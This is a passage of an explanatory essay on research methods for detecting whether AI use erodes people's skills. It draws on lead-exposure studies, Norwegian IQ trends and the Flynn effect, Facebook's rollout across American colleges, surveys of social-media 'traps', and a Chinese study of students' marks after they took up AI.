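The design assumes that children in the high-lead areas had no other reason to improve faster, such as schools getting better in busy towns at the same time. It also cancels out anything that changed equally for every Swedish child. Its agreement with the American cohort studies still matters, because the two kinds of study could go wrong for different reasons. Family poverty could distort the comparison of individual children, but it would distort the Swedish result only if it had changed along with the lead in the moss.

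### Adding up the loss

Lanphear reports that the world's children lost 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019. With about 140 million births a year, that is roughly 5.5 points per child. Researchers calculate such totals by estimating the lead levels in children's blood in each country, then using a curve like the one from the seven cohorts to estimate the IQ loss.

Many countries have tested few children, so the blood lead levels used for them are estimates. Four of the seven cohorts were American, and the curve may be different where children are malnourished or leave school early. The curve is also steepest at low doses, where the effect of lead is small enough that ordinary differences between families could produce the same pattern. The total also depends on the level of lead chosen as harmless. Estimates of deaths can vary widely with such choices. Lanphear gives 5.5 million deaths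 from cardiovascular disease due to lead in 2019, while WHO's *Countries move to accelerate action against lead poisoning* (2026) puts all deaths to which lead contributes at more than 3.5 million a year.

Adding up IQ points across people is questionable, because the total of 765 million doesn't measure anything real, and a child who loses five points may never notice. But a small loss that everyone shares has large effects at the extremes. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone loses five points, that share rises to 4.8%, so the number of people with serious difficulties roughly doubles although no individual has changed much. The total is a rough guide to the size of the problem, but the evidence that a problem exists doesn't depend on it.

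### How far AI resembles lead

Researchers studying lead never found a group of children without it. They detected the harm by comparing children who had more lead with children who had less, and by following what happened as lead levels declined. The same approach could work for AI. Even when almost every student uses a chatbot, some will use it far more than others, and some will have to cut back when a school or a company changes its rules. Parikh and colleagues suggest studying such changes, including a platform's changes to its safety filters, as natural experiments. Kehoe's mistake is also easy to repeat, since people who don't use AI may still be exposed to it through their schools and doctors.

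Exposure to AI is much harder to measure than exposure to lead. A tooth shows how much lead a child absorbed, regardless of what the child remembers, and a microgram of lead is the same in every child. An hour with a chatbot can mean asking for an explanation of fractions or copying out the answers. Parikh and colleagues propose recording which tools people use, how often, for what purpose and how much they depend on them, but no single number would combine these measures. They also note that a chatbot adapts to each person, so two people who use it every day don't receive the same exposure.

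Lead exposure was concentrated among the poor, which could make lead look more harmful than it was. With AI, confounding may run in the opposite direction. In a US survey that Parikh and colleagues use, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a degree. Heavy users may therefore do better on many tests for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

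Lead researchers could extend their curves to Patterson's natural level. There is no natural amount of help with thinking, and although chatbot use started from zero, people already relied on other tools by then. It is also unclear whether zero is the best amount of AI use. Lead does nothing useful in the body, so any effect it had was likely to be harmful, and officials could aim to remove it completely. People use AI because it helps them, and Parikh and colleagues expect that moderate use may be beneficial and extreme use harmful. A study might find that pupils who use a chatbot for ten hours a week write worse than those who use it for two, but this would not show whether two hours is better or worse than none.

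The lead in petrol was also the same in 1975 as in 1925, so researchers could combine seven cohorts from different countries and decades into one curve. Companies replace their AI models every few months. By the end of a ten-year study like Needleman's, begun in 2023, the students would have used dozens of different systems, and researchers might learn little from it about the one on sale by then.

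According to Needleman, industry paid for virtually all research on lead for about 50 years and directed most of the money to Kehoe. The companies that sell AI hold the records of its use. Parikh and colleagues want governments to require these companies to share the records with independent researchers, much as drug companies must keep monitoring the safety of medicines already on sale.

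## Norwegian conscripts: intelligence scores across birth cohorts

Researchers measured much of the harm from lead in IQ points. IQ scores are useful for comparing children who took the same test at about the same time, but they work badly for comparing generations, because test publishers adjust the scoring so that each generation averages 100.

### How an IQ score is made

When a publisher prepares an intelligence test, it gives the questions to a reference group, a sample that represents the population at each age. The group's average result becomes an IQ of 100, and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread, becomes 15 points. Suppose the reference group answers 40 questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Someone who answers 48 correctly is one standard deviation above average and has an IQ of 115. Twenty years later, a new reference group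 averages 44 with the same standard deviation, and the publisher resets 44 to an IQ of 100. Someone who answers 48 correctly now has an IQ of 107.5.

The average IQ is 100 both times because IQ is a norm-referenced score. The rise from 40 to 44 is visible only in the number of correct answers, which is a fixed-scale score as long as the questions stay the same. Some testing programmes, such as the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, change many of their questions but keep a common scale.

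### What resetting hid

In 1984 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, measured the hidden change by collecting 73 studies, with about 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48, in which the same people had taken an older and a newer test. They tended to score higher on the older test, because its reference group had done worse than the newer test's group. If a class averages 108 on a test from 1947 and 100 on a test from 1972, the average person of 1947 would have scored about 92 by the standards of 1972.

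From these gaps, Flynn estimated that white Americans had gained 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. The average IQ stayed at 100 because publishers kept resetting it. They still do so every 15 to 20 years, according to the website HumanProgress. Researchers have since found similar gains in many countries and call them the Flynn effect.

Out-of-date norms also affected how many children were classed as intellectually disabled. Graham (2001) cites Flynn's finding that the number of American children officially classed this way fell by about 70% between 1947 and 1972. Psychologists were still comparing children with an older, lower-scoring reference group, so fewer fell below the cut-off.

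Flynn's result was puzzling because average scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, fell during the last two decades of the same period. The SAT had a fixed scale, but a wider range of students had begun to take it, which probably explains part of the fall. Tracking a whole population requires a fixed scale and the same kind of test-takers each year.

### Three decades of conscripts

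Norway's armed forces have tested young men every year since the 1950s as part of conscription. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, describe a test that has never changed. In its three parts, conscripts complete patterns of figures, match words with similar meanings and solve mathematical problems.

Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg analysed these scores in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). Their data covered the vast majority of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991, more than 700,000 in all. Average scores rose roughly 3 points from the 1962 birth cohort to the 1975 cohort, then fell roughly 5 points by the 1991 cohort, to below the 1962 level.

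Some researchers had suggested that the fall in scores was genetic, with parents of lower ability having more children, and that better schools and nutrition had hidden the effect until their benefits ran out. If so, the average would have fallen because lower-scoring families made up a growing share of the population, even if nothing had changed within any family.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers. Two brothers born in 1978 and 1988 have the same parents, so there is no reason to expect the younger one to have inherited worse genes. If the fall came only from changes in who was having children, he should score about the same as his brother, apart from the small disadvantage later-born children usually have. If something in the environment was lowering scores by 5 points every 16 years, he should score about 3 points lower still.

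Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explain that a simple version of this comparison found the rise and the fall within families too, but the fall was much smaller than the one across families. They then looked only at families whose first two children were boys and adjusted for three problems:

- Brothers of very high scorers usually score closer to the average, because part of a high score is luck.
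- The gap between first-born and later-born children can itself change, for example if more younger brothers finish school.
- Towards the end of the period, more men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. The raw averages therefore made the fall look smaller than it was.

After these adjustments, the trend within families matched the trend across families. The result depends on the adjustments, since the simpler comparison would not have ruled out another cause. But each adjustment corrects a known problem. The data also directly contradicted the genetic explanation, because lower-scoring men did not have more children than higher-scoring men.

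The comparison between brothers rules out genes and anything else that differs only between families. It can't identify the environmental cause, because schools, diet, television and computers could all have changed between one brother's childhood and the next.

Comparing siblings could also help in studying AI's effect on test scores. If a country's scores fall after 2022, comparing students who left school before then with their younger siblings would show whether the fall came from a change in which families took the test. But many of the younger siblings also missed months of school in the pandemic, and the comparison could not separate that effect from AI's.

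### Whether the test still measured the same thing

A test question can become harder or easier over time even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a vocabulary question asks for a synonym for "wireless", and the answer is "radio". Most people in 1957 would have found it easy, but an equally bright 18-year-old today might think of an internet connection.

Psychologists call a test measurement invariant if people with the same ability get the same score on average, whichever generation they belong to. To check this, they use an equation for each part of the test:

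score = *a* + *b* × ability + other influences

Here *b* is how strongly the score depends on ability, and *a* is what a person of average ability scores. Researchers fit the equation to each generation, first letting *a* and *b* differ between generations and then requiring them to be the same. If the second version fits about as well as the first, they can treat a change in scores as a change in ability. If it fits much worse, something about the test has changed. A lower *a*, for example, means people of the same ability now find that part harder.

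*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004) checked five tests, mostly with Dutch data, and found that they were not invariant. Nordmo and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Norway. Scores there rose until 1993, mostly on the figure patterns, and then fell on words and mathematics. A general loss of ability should have lowered scores on all three parts. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, RiotIQ's summary of the study, reports that scores on the figure patterns have held steady for the past generation, while scores in mathematics are now lower than in 1957.

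According to RiotIQ, the researchers believe that some of the words have become dated and that Norwegian schools now focus more on mathematical concepts and less on calculation by hand. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites another study that gives a similar explanation and also mentions reliance on digital tools for calculation.

This is a strong objection to the claim that young Norwegians became less intelligent, but they may still have lost something. If the words on the test are simply old, a lower vocabulary score is not a loss. The fall in mathematics scores could well be a real decline in unassisted performance, caused by schools and calculators. Whether that decline harmed anyone depends on what people gained in exchange and how often they need to calculate without a machine, neither of which the army's test measured.

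The same difficulty will arise with AI. A fall in essay marks could mean that students reason less well, or only that they have had less practice writing by hand for an hour. Giving them several tests that depend on different skills, as the Norwegian army did, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Rises and falls elsewhere

Scores have stopped rising or begun to fall in several other countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. According to the review of Nordic testing, Danish scores rose for men born between the 1940s and the 1980s, then levelled off or fell for those born in the 1990s. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997, then fell.

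Changes in the test can't explain every fall in scores. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* compares students who took the same test of reasoning with figures in 2012, 2018 and 2022. The test was measurement invariant, meaning it measured the same ability in the same way each year, and scores fell by about 5 IQ points per decade. At least two-thirds of the fall came before 2018, so chatbots did not cause it, and the pandemic did not cause most of it. In Norway, by contrast, scores for reasoning with figures held steady.

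*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that Austrian scores, by contrast, rose between 2005 and 2018, but that results on different parts of the test became less closely related. A single average would not show this second change.

These trends began before generative AI and differ by country and skill, so a study of AI's effect on scores would need several earlier measurements of the same skill in the same country to estimate the existing trend.

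### Age, period and cohort

Bratsberg and Rogeberg place the turning point among men born in 1975, and Nordmo and colleagues place it in 1993, when those men were 18. Because the army tests all conscripts at about the same age, we can't tell from the scores whether something went wrong only for people born after 1975 or for everyone alive after 1993.

This is an example of a general problem. Researchers distinguish age effects, which come from growing older, period effects, which come from what is happening in a particular year, and cohort effects, which come from being born at a particular time. The difficulty is that

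age = year − birth year

so anyone who knows two of these also knows the third. Suppose that a child's score rises by 2 points with each year of age and that something in the environment takes away 1 point each calendar year, while birth year has no effect. Apart from a constant, the score is 2 × age − year. Since year equals age plus birth year, the same score is also age − birth year. The second formula describes a different world, in which children gain only 1 point for each year of age, those born a year later score 1 point lower, and the calendar year has no effect. Both formulas give exactly the same score for every child in every year, so more data would not help to choose between them.

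Following one group of children over time has the same problem, because each year they are a year older and AI has been around a year longer. If their scores rise by 1 point a year, they may be gaining 1 point from development and losing nothing to AI, or gaining 2 points from development and losing 1 to AI.

Testing people of different ages in the same year avoids period effects but confuses age with birth cohort. Dickinson and Hiscock estimated in 2010 that about 85% of an apparent decline in IQ between the ages of 20 and 70 was due to the Flynn effect, because the older people had grown up when scores were lower. Williams and Scurrell warn in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that long-term monitoring of harm from AI could confuse age and cohort effects in the same way.

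The problem is less severe when a change is sudden. The identity prevents researchers from separating steady trends, but it does not prevent them from finding a bend. Suppose researchers test children born in four different years, at the ages shown here:

| Born | Tested in 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 2009 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| 2011 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
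| 2013 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

If all four groups began to improve more slowly after 2022, neither age nor birth year would be a likely explanation, because the groups ranged in age from 9 to 15 at the time and each was born in a different year. Researchers can also use the table to compare 14-year-olds in four different years.

Something that happened around 2022 would be the most likely cause of such a bend, but it need not be AI, since schools were still recovering from the pandemic. People also took up AI over several years, so any bend it caused might be too gentle to notice. Researchers could look for a sharper bend among children who used AI more or whose schools adopted it earlier. Finding one would strengthen the case that AI was the cause, but this comparison would not detect any effect that reached all the children equally.

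### What a cohort study of AI would need

A cohort study follows the same people for years and measures both what they were exposed to and what happened to them. Few such studies of AI exist. International Business Times' *Scientists Are Studying What AI Does To Young Brains* (2026) describes a review that found research on adolescents and AI is fragmented and moving far more slowly than adoption. The evidence on adults is also thin. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a study of brain activity that followed 54 people through three 20-minute essay sessions over four months. The paper concludes that lasting mental decline from AI remains a hypothesis.

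Parikh and colleagues sketch a larger study of whether chatbots cause depression in adolescents. It would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds who have never been diagnosed with depression and record their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app-usage logs. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, meaning a doctor's diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. The analysis would adjust for earlier mental health, family income and status, social media use and friendships.

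The paper lists several difficulties. Adolescents who are prone to depression may turn to chatbots for support, which would make chatbots look harmful even if they weren't. Any harm might come from losing the sleep or company that the chatbot replaced. "Daily use" is also hard to define when the products change during the study.

The same design could test for a loss of skill, with an unassisted writing or reasoning test as the outcome. Weak writers may rely on chatbots more, just as unhappy teenagers may, so the study would need a measure of how well each student wrote before using one. By the time of Parikh and colleagues' paper, about two-thirds of American teenagers had used a chatbot, so most 15-year-olds who joined a study now would have no measurement from before they first used one.

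The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed nearly 12,000 American children since 2015. They were born between 2005 and 2009, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), so they were 13 to 17 when ChatGPT came out. The oldest turned 16 in 2021 and the youngest in 2025, so researchers can compare 16-year-olds before and after chatbots. The pandemic complicates this comparison because it disrupted school for the two groups at different ages.

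A good study would also need logs of what people do with AI, because people are bad at estimating their own use of technology. Even some experiments lack them. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) let one group use ChatGPT freely during eight sessions of puzzles, reading and other mental tasks, but didn't record what they asked it. A control group did the same tasks without it. The trial did include repeated unassisted tests, and everyone took the same parts of an intelligence test before and after. The control group matters because people often do better on a test the second time just from having seen it before. The AI group became more efficient without any measurable cognitive change, but seven weeks is too short to reveal a slow loss.

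OpenAI has usage logs that independent researchers lack. Digital Watch Observatory's *OpenAI tracks how AI shapes student performance over time* describes a project with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a research group at Stanford University. The project combines records of how students use AI with exams and classroom observation, in trials involving tens of thousands of students. The scale is valuable, but OpenAI is helping to judge its own product. The results would also show what students can do alone only if they took some of the tests without AI.

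King's College London is running a study of digital technology in general. Imperial College London's *Effects of technology on cognition in youth* explains that researchers planned to start inviting children from an earlier project in September 2026 and to test their memory, attention and thinking online every six months. Children take the tests at home, where a researcher can't easily check whether they had help, and parents complete most of the questionnaires for those under 15.

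The most ambitious cohort is the AI Century Study, which the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a non-profit research organisation, announced in March 2026. AIR plans to follow children and their families across the United States for 100 years, using surveys, interviews and school, work and health records (*The AI Century Study*). In October, AIR hired Gaya Dowling, who had led the ABCD Study from the start, to direct it (American Institutes for Research, 2026).

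AIR plans to begin with "AI-native" children, who have never lived without generative AI. They cannot have been tested before it existed, but the study will include communities with very different access to technology, and the children's parents may remember or have records of working without AI. New groups of children would need to join every few years so that researchers could compare people of the same age in different years. All the groups would need to take some of the same tests, because a child's score could fall from 100 at age 8 to 97 at age 16 only because the newer version of the test compares the child with a stronger reference group.

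Long studies also lose participants. Bratsberg and Rogeberg used brothers' results to infer that the missing Norwegian conscripts would probably have scored low. A study of AI could recruit siblings to make similar estimates for participants who drop out.

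## Facebook's spread through American colleges

Researchers studying the decline in Norwegian conscripts' scores had no group of young men who had clearly escaped its cause. A new technology sometimes reaches some places before others, so the places still without it can serve as a comparison group for a while. Economists call this a staggered rollout, and Facebook's early growth is a well-studied example.

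Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004, and at first only people with a Harvard email address could join. The company then let in other colleges a batch at a time, until it opened the site to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, say the company probably expanded gradually because it had few servers, wanted the site to feel exclusive, and wanted new members to find people they already knew. Once a college got access, most of its students joined quickly. By September 2005 the first 100 colleges had 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates.

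Braghieri and colleagues compared whole colleges because so few students stayed off Facebook that comparing users with non-users inside one college would have failed almost immediately. They needed to know when each college got Facebook and how its students felt before and after.

Earlier researchers had published the dates when Facebook reached the first 100 colleges. Braghieri and colleagues found the dates for another 675 using old copies of Facebook's front page, saved in an online archive called the Wayback Machine. The page listed the colleges that had access. Their data on students came from the National College Health Assessment, a questionnaire that many colleges gave their students once or twice a year. The questions stayed the same from spring 2000 to spring 2008, and students submitted more than 430,000 responses in that time. The main analysis used about 360,000 of them, all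 from full-time undergraduates.

The questionnaire had no question about Facebook, so nobody knows which of these students had an account. Braghieri and colleagues counted students as exposed if their college had access. Their results therefore combine the effect on students who joined with any effect on students who didn't join but whose friends did. Vaccine researchers call this combination the overall effect.

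### Subtracting one change from another

The colleges that got Facebook first were larger and more selective, and their students had worse mental health even before it arrived. A comparison of colleges with and without Facebook in late 2004 would therefore have included that gap in the site's estimated effect, and a before-and-after comparison at one college would have included the effects of everything else that happened that year.

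Difference-in-differences compares the change at colleges that got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. Suppose a well-being score falls from 60 to 56 at a college that gets Facebook and from 70 to 69 at one that is still waiting. The first college lost 4 points and the second lost 1, so the estimated effect is −4 − (−1) = −3 points. Neither the 10-point gap at the start nor anything that lowered both scores equally affects the estimate.

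With many colleges joining at different times, there are many such comparisons to choose from. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, keep them apart by grouping colleges according to the period *g* in which they first had access. The effect on group *g* in a later period *t* is

effect(*g*, *t*) = change in group *g* from period *g* − 1 to period *t* − change over the same time in groups that still have no access at *t*

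Period *g* − 1 is the last one before the group joined. For colleges that joined in autumn 2004, the effect in spring 2005 is the change in their students' mental health since spring 2004, minus the change over the same year at colleges that did not join until autumn 2005. Researchers estimate the effect separately for each group in each period and can then average the estimates, for example across all groups with two semesters of access.

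The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook, the average score at the colleges that joined would have changed by the same amount as at the colleges still waiting. The scores themselves can differ. Researchers can't test this assumption directly, because they can't observe Harvard in 2005 without Facebook, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. Braghieri and colleagues found that in the eight semesters before a college joined, the differences in trend between it and the others were all close to zero.

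This is good evidence, but it covers only the period before Facebook arrived. If the most selective colleges had become more stressful in 2004 for some other reason, the earlier trends would still have been parallel, and the estimate would have wrongly attributed that stress to Facebook. The formula also assumes that students didn't react before Facebook reached their college, for instance by feeling left out while they waited. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that the standard notation implicitly rules out such reactions.

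Braghieri and colleagues therefore also compared students at the same college who answered the same round of the questionnaire. By early 2006, Facebook had been available to a first-year student at Harvard for one full semester, and to a fourth-year student for more than three. Students with longer access had worse mental health, even after adjustment for age and year of study. Something that made Harvard as a whole more stressful would have affected both students, so it can't easily explain this result.

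### What happened to the students

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues compare this with estimates from other studies, in which losing a job has an effect about four and a half times as large.

They also translated the index into more familiar terms. In a separate survey, more than 500 students answered both the original questions and the standard screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, which showed how the two sets of answers corresponded. On this basis, Facebook raised the share of students with depression from 25% to about 27%, and the share with generalized anxiety disorder from 16% to about 18%. It had almost no effect on anorexia or bulimia.

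Greater willingness to admit to depression probably doesn't explain the increase in reported depression. If Facebook had reduced the stigma, fewer students would probably have skipped the questions about mental health, and more might have admitted to taking illegal drugs, but neither happened. The students whom Braghieri and colleagues rated as most vulnerable, based on characteristics such as age and sex, also became more likely to report being diagnosed, having therapy or taking antidepressants. These are self-reports too, but students are less likely to be vague about a prescription than about a mood.

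The effect on studying is less clear. The share of students who said depression, anxiety or seasonal affective disorder had hurt their academic work rose by 3 percentage points, from 13%, but average grades hardly changed. Braghieri and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that instructors may grade on a curve.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from students' own use of Facebook and how much from other people's use. If only the roughly 15% of students who stayed off the site had suffered, their mental health would have had to worsen by 0.57 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid individuals to leave Facebook while their friends stayed on it, and found about as large an effect on depression as the college study did. This suggests that people's own use caused most of the harm, although the two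 studies were 14 years apart and covered different people.

Braghieri and colleagues think the main cause was that students compared themselves with others and felt worse as a result. The effect was larger for students with credit card debt and for those who lived off campus, who probably missed more of the social life they saw online.

Facebook also led students to believe that their classmates drank more, and this change was greatest among students living off campus. Students' reports of their own drinking rose much less. Their estimates of how much others drank became no more accurate, and on one measure became less accurate. Students were presumably seeing photographs of parties and forgetting that people rarely post pictures of quiet evenings.

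This evidence is indirect, because nobody measured how often students compared themselves with others, and students living off campus may differ in other ways. The main alternative explanation, that Facebook distracted students from their work, has less support. The share of students who had a problem with the internet or computer games rose by only about 5%, which could be chance.

### When an earlier adopter is the control

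A college that already has Facebook is a poor control for one that is just getting it if the effect of Facebook is still growing, because the first college's scores are still changing too. These invented scores illustrate the problem. College A gets Facebook in period 2, college B gets it in period 3, and college C is still waiting. Nothing else affects the scores.

| Period | College A | College B | College C |
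|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 47 | 49 | 50 |

Facebook's effect on A is −1 at first and −3 a period later, and its effect on B is −1. To estimate the effect on B, a researcher takes B's change between periods 2 and 3, which is −1, and subtracts the change at a control college. If the control is C, whose score did not change, the estimate is −1 − 0 = −1, which is correct. If the control is A, whose score fell by 2 over the same time, the estimate is −1 − (−2) = +1, which wrongly suggests that Facebook made B's students happier.

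If A's score had stayed at 49, A would have been a good control. The error comes from subtracting harm that was still building up.

Researchers rarely chose a control like A on purpose. For years they put all their data into a single regression, called a two-way fixed effects model, which adjusts for each college's average and each date's average. In 2021 Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that this regression's estimate is a weighted average of all the possible comparisons between pairs of groups, including the comparison of B with A. For colleges A and B alone, the estimate is zero, because the correct −1 from period 2 and the false +1 from period 3 cancel. A researcher would conclude that Facebook was harmless, although it had harmed the students at both colleges.

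Callaway and Sant'Anna's formula avoids this by using as controls only groups that still have no access. Braghieri and colleagues ran the old regression and four newer methods, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's. In the old regression, the harm stayed about level after Facebook arrived, but in all the newer methods it grew. They think the old regression was probably biased in the way just described. Their main estimate of 0.085 comes from that regression, so it may be too low.

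Studies of AI probably carry the same risk. If people lose skill gradually, early adopters will still be losing it when later ones start using AI, and a study that compares the two groups could make AI look harmless or even helpful. Researchers have since used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method on Chinese secondary students who took up AI at different times.

### After the last college joined

The colleges in the questionnaire data joined Facebook in four groups between spring 2004 and autumn 2005. After that, the newer methods had no colleges without Facebook to use for comparison. Even for the first group, Braghieri and colleagues could estimate the effect only up to two semesters after the one in which it joined. The questionnaire ran for another two and a half years, but they could not use those responses to estimate later effects with this method. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation*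 (2022) describes the general problem. Once every group has the technology, researchers have no untreated data from which to estimate what would have happened without it.

Most of the worrying trend came later. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. They assumed that students used Facebook about as much after 2005 as before, that its effect stayed the same, and that the harm didn't build up over time. They acknowledge that their own evidence casts doubt on the last assumption. They also warn that their estimates can't show the effect of later features, such as a feed ranked by an algorithm. The 24% is therefore a rough guess about a period the method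 could not measure.

The method also misses any change that all the colleges shared, for the same reason that the 4 points cancelled in the invented test. Students at colleges without Facebook had friends at colleges that had it. If those friends became harder to reach or started talking about things they had seen online, the students without Facebook were already partly exposed, and the estimate leaves out that part of the effect.

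OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public all at once, so there was no comparison group like the colleges still waiting for Facebook. Researchers can compare schools and companies that bought AI tools at different times, but students at a school without a licence could still use a chatbot at home.

### Pricing a world without the app

When no unexposed group is left, researchers can still ask people how much they would pay for one to exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students this in the summer of 2023 about TikTok and Instagram and, for comparison, about navigation apps such as Google Maps.

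Economists usually measure the value of a free app by finding out how much they would have to pay someone to give it up. Each student made a series of choices between keeping the app and deactivating it for four weeks for a sum of money. The researchers varied the sum until they had narrowed the student's price to a $20 range. A computer then drew an offer, and only students whose price was below it could get the deal. Students who overstated their price risked losing a deal they wanted, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

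The students priced three situations. In the first, a student left the app while everyone else stayed. In the second, the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at the university to leave in exchange for payment. In the third, one randomly chosen student would decide whether all the participants, including that student, had to leave. Here students could also offer to give up money to make everyone leave, and the researchers would pay each of the others just enough to make up for the loss of the app.

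| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram | Navigation apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Payment needed when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Payment needed for everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

The average TikTok user needed to be paid $55 to quit TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to this user, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24, and being the only one without it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. Students use the app because being left out is worse. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked users who said they would rather live in a world without the app why they still used it, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out.

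Comparing users with non-users would have given the wrong answer here. Users would have seemed better off because TikTok had made life worse for both groups, and more so for non-users.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) states in its summary for policymakers that the average student would pay to remove both TikTok and Instagram from campus. The data support this for TikTok, but Instagram users' answers varied so widely, with a standard deviation of $106 among 235 users, that the true average could easily be zero rather than the reported −$6. The median Instagram user wanted to be paid about $10 for everyone to leave. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for everyone to leave, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it, perhaps because four weeks off is more attractive than a permanent ban.

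The result for navigation apps raises another problem. The average payment needed fell by $32 when the question changed from leaving alone to everyone leaving, although few people feel left out because others are using a map. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may dislike big technology companies, or seeing other people on their phones. If the whole $32 came from the way the question works, adding it back for the other two apps would make Instagram worth about $26 to the average user and TikTok about $8, so neither average would be negative. This is the worst case, and some of the dislike is probably real. When asked directly, also, only 5% of students wanted a world without navigation apps, compared with more than half for TikTok and Instagram. The study gives good evidence that many users feel trapped, but weaker evidence that the average user does.

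The mass deactivation also never took place. The researchers had promised to carry it out at any university where they could recruit two-thirds of the students, and they never reached that share. They concede that this came close to deceiving the participants, but saw no other practical way to make the choice feel real. On average, Instagram and navigation users put the chance of a mass deactivation at about 45%. The Instagram users who thought it more likely were more in favor of everyone leaving, so doubt about the plan probably didn't create the result.

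Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

Finally, the method measures what people want, which can differ from what harms them. Students can only price losses they know about. Most of these students were about 21 and had probably never known a campus without Instagram, so they had to imagine one. They may have imagined it too favorably, as people tend to when they judge the past.

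### Parents and AI

The closest equivalent for AI is a set of experiments with parents of teenagers, which Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues ran online in 2025 and reported in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025). PNAS has since published the study, according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026). In the main experiment, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. They gave one answer for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One in every hundred participants received either the subscription or a sum of money, depending on their answer for the case closest to the true share.

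Parents offered about $1.83 more for every 10-point rise in the share of other teenagers using AI. As that share rose from 20% to 80%, the average offer increased by more than 60%.

The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which high school students who had used AI without restrictions did nearly 20% worse on a quantitative test taken without it. These parents had expected AI to help with such skills, but now expected it to harm them. They still offered about as much for the subscription as the other parents did. However, 57% of them said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

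If these parents are typical, AI sales to families are poor evidence of whether parents think AI is good for children, just as steady ticket prices in Key West were poor evidence of the state of the reef. Parents may buy it only because they fear their child will fall behind. In two follow-up experiments, support for a ban didn't fall as use spread, although it should have if parents were taking other people's use as a sign that the product is good.

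The evidence of a trap is weaker than for TikTok, mainly because the question about a ban involved no money, so parents could agree with one without giving anything up. When parents who favoured a ban were asked why they still let their child use AI, only about 20% mentioned falling behind, although this was the most common type of answer. About half the people who started the survey failed a question about how the payment worked and could not continue. Those who continued saw all four shares together, which may have encouraged them to raise their offer each time. A better test would ask parents how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for every student at their child's school to stop using AI for a term.

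## Chinese secondary students who took up AI at different times

Students started using AI at different times, even though ChatGPT had no staggered rollout like Facebook's. In one county in central China, almost no secondary students used generative AI in autumn 2022, and about 80% did by June 2025. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses students' different start dates to estimate how AI affected their marks.

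The county has more than a million people and a GDP per person of just under $6,000 a year. The study covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18), or 90% of the county's secondary school students. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of records, but only one year for students who had just changed schools. The records include monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects and scores for weekend homework. Students collected and handed in their homework through an online platform, which recorded how long they took.

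Nobody had logged the students' use of AI. In late June 2025, the bureau had teachers send their classes a questionnaire asking when each student had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they now spent on it. More than 96% gave valid answers. Use grew slowly until autumn 2024, then faster as the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu used Callaway and Sant'Anna's difference-in-differences method, with students who never took up AI as the comparison group. Because they compared individual students rather than whole schools, they measured only the effect of each student's own exposure.

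### Better homework and worse exams

The researchers set the average score of students not using AI to 100, so a 20% fall is 20 points on that scale.

| Outcome | Effect of using AI | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | 6–10 months |
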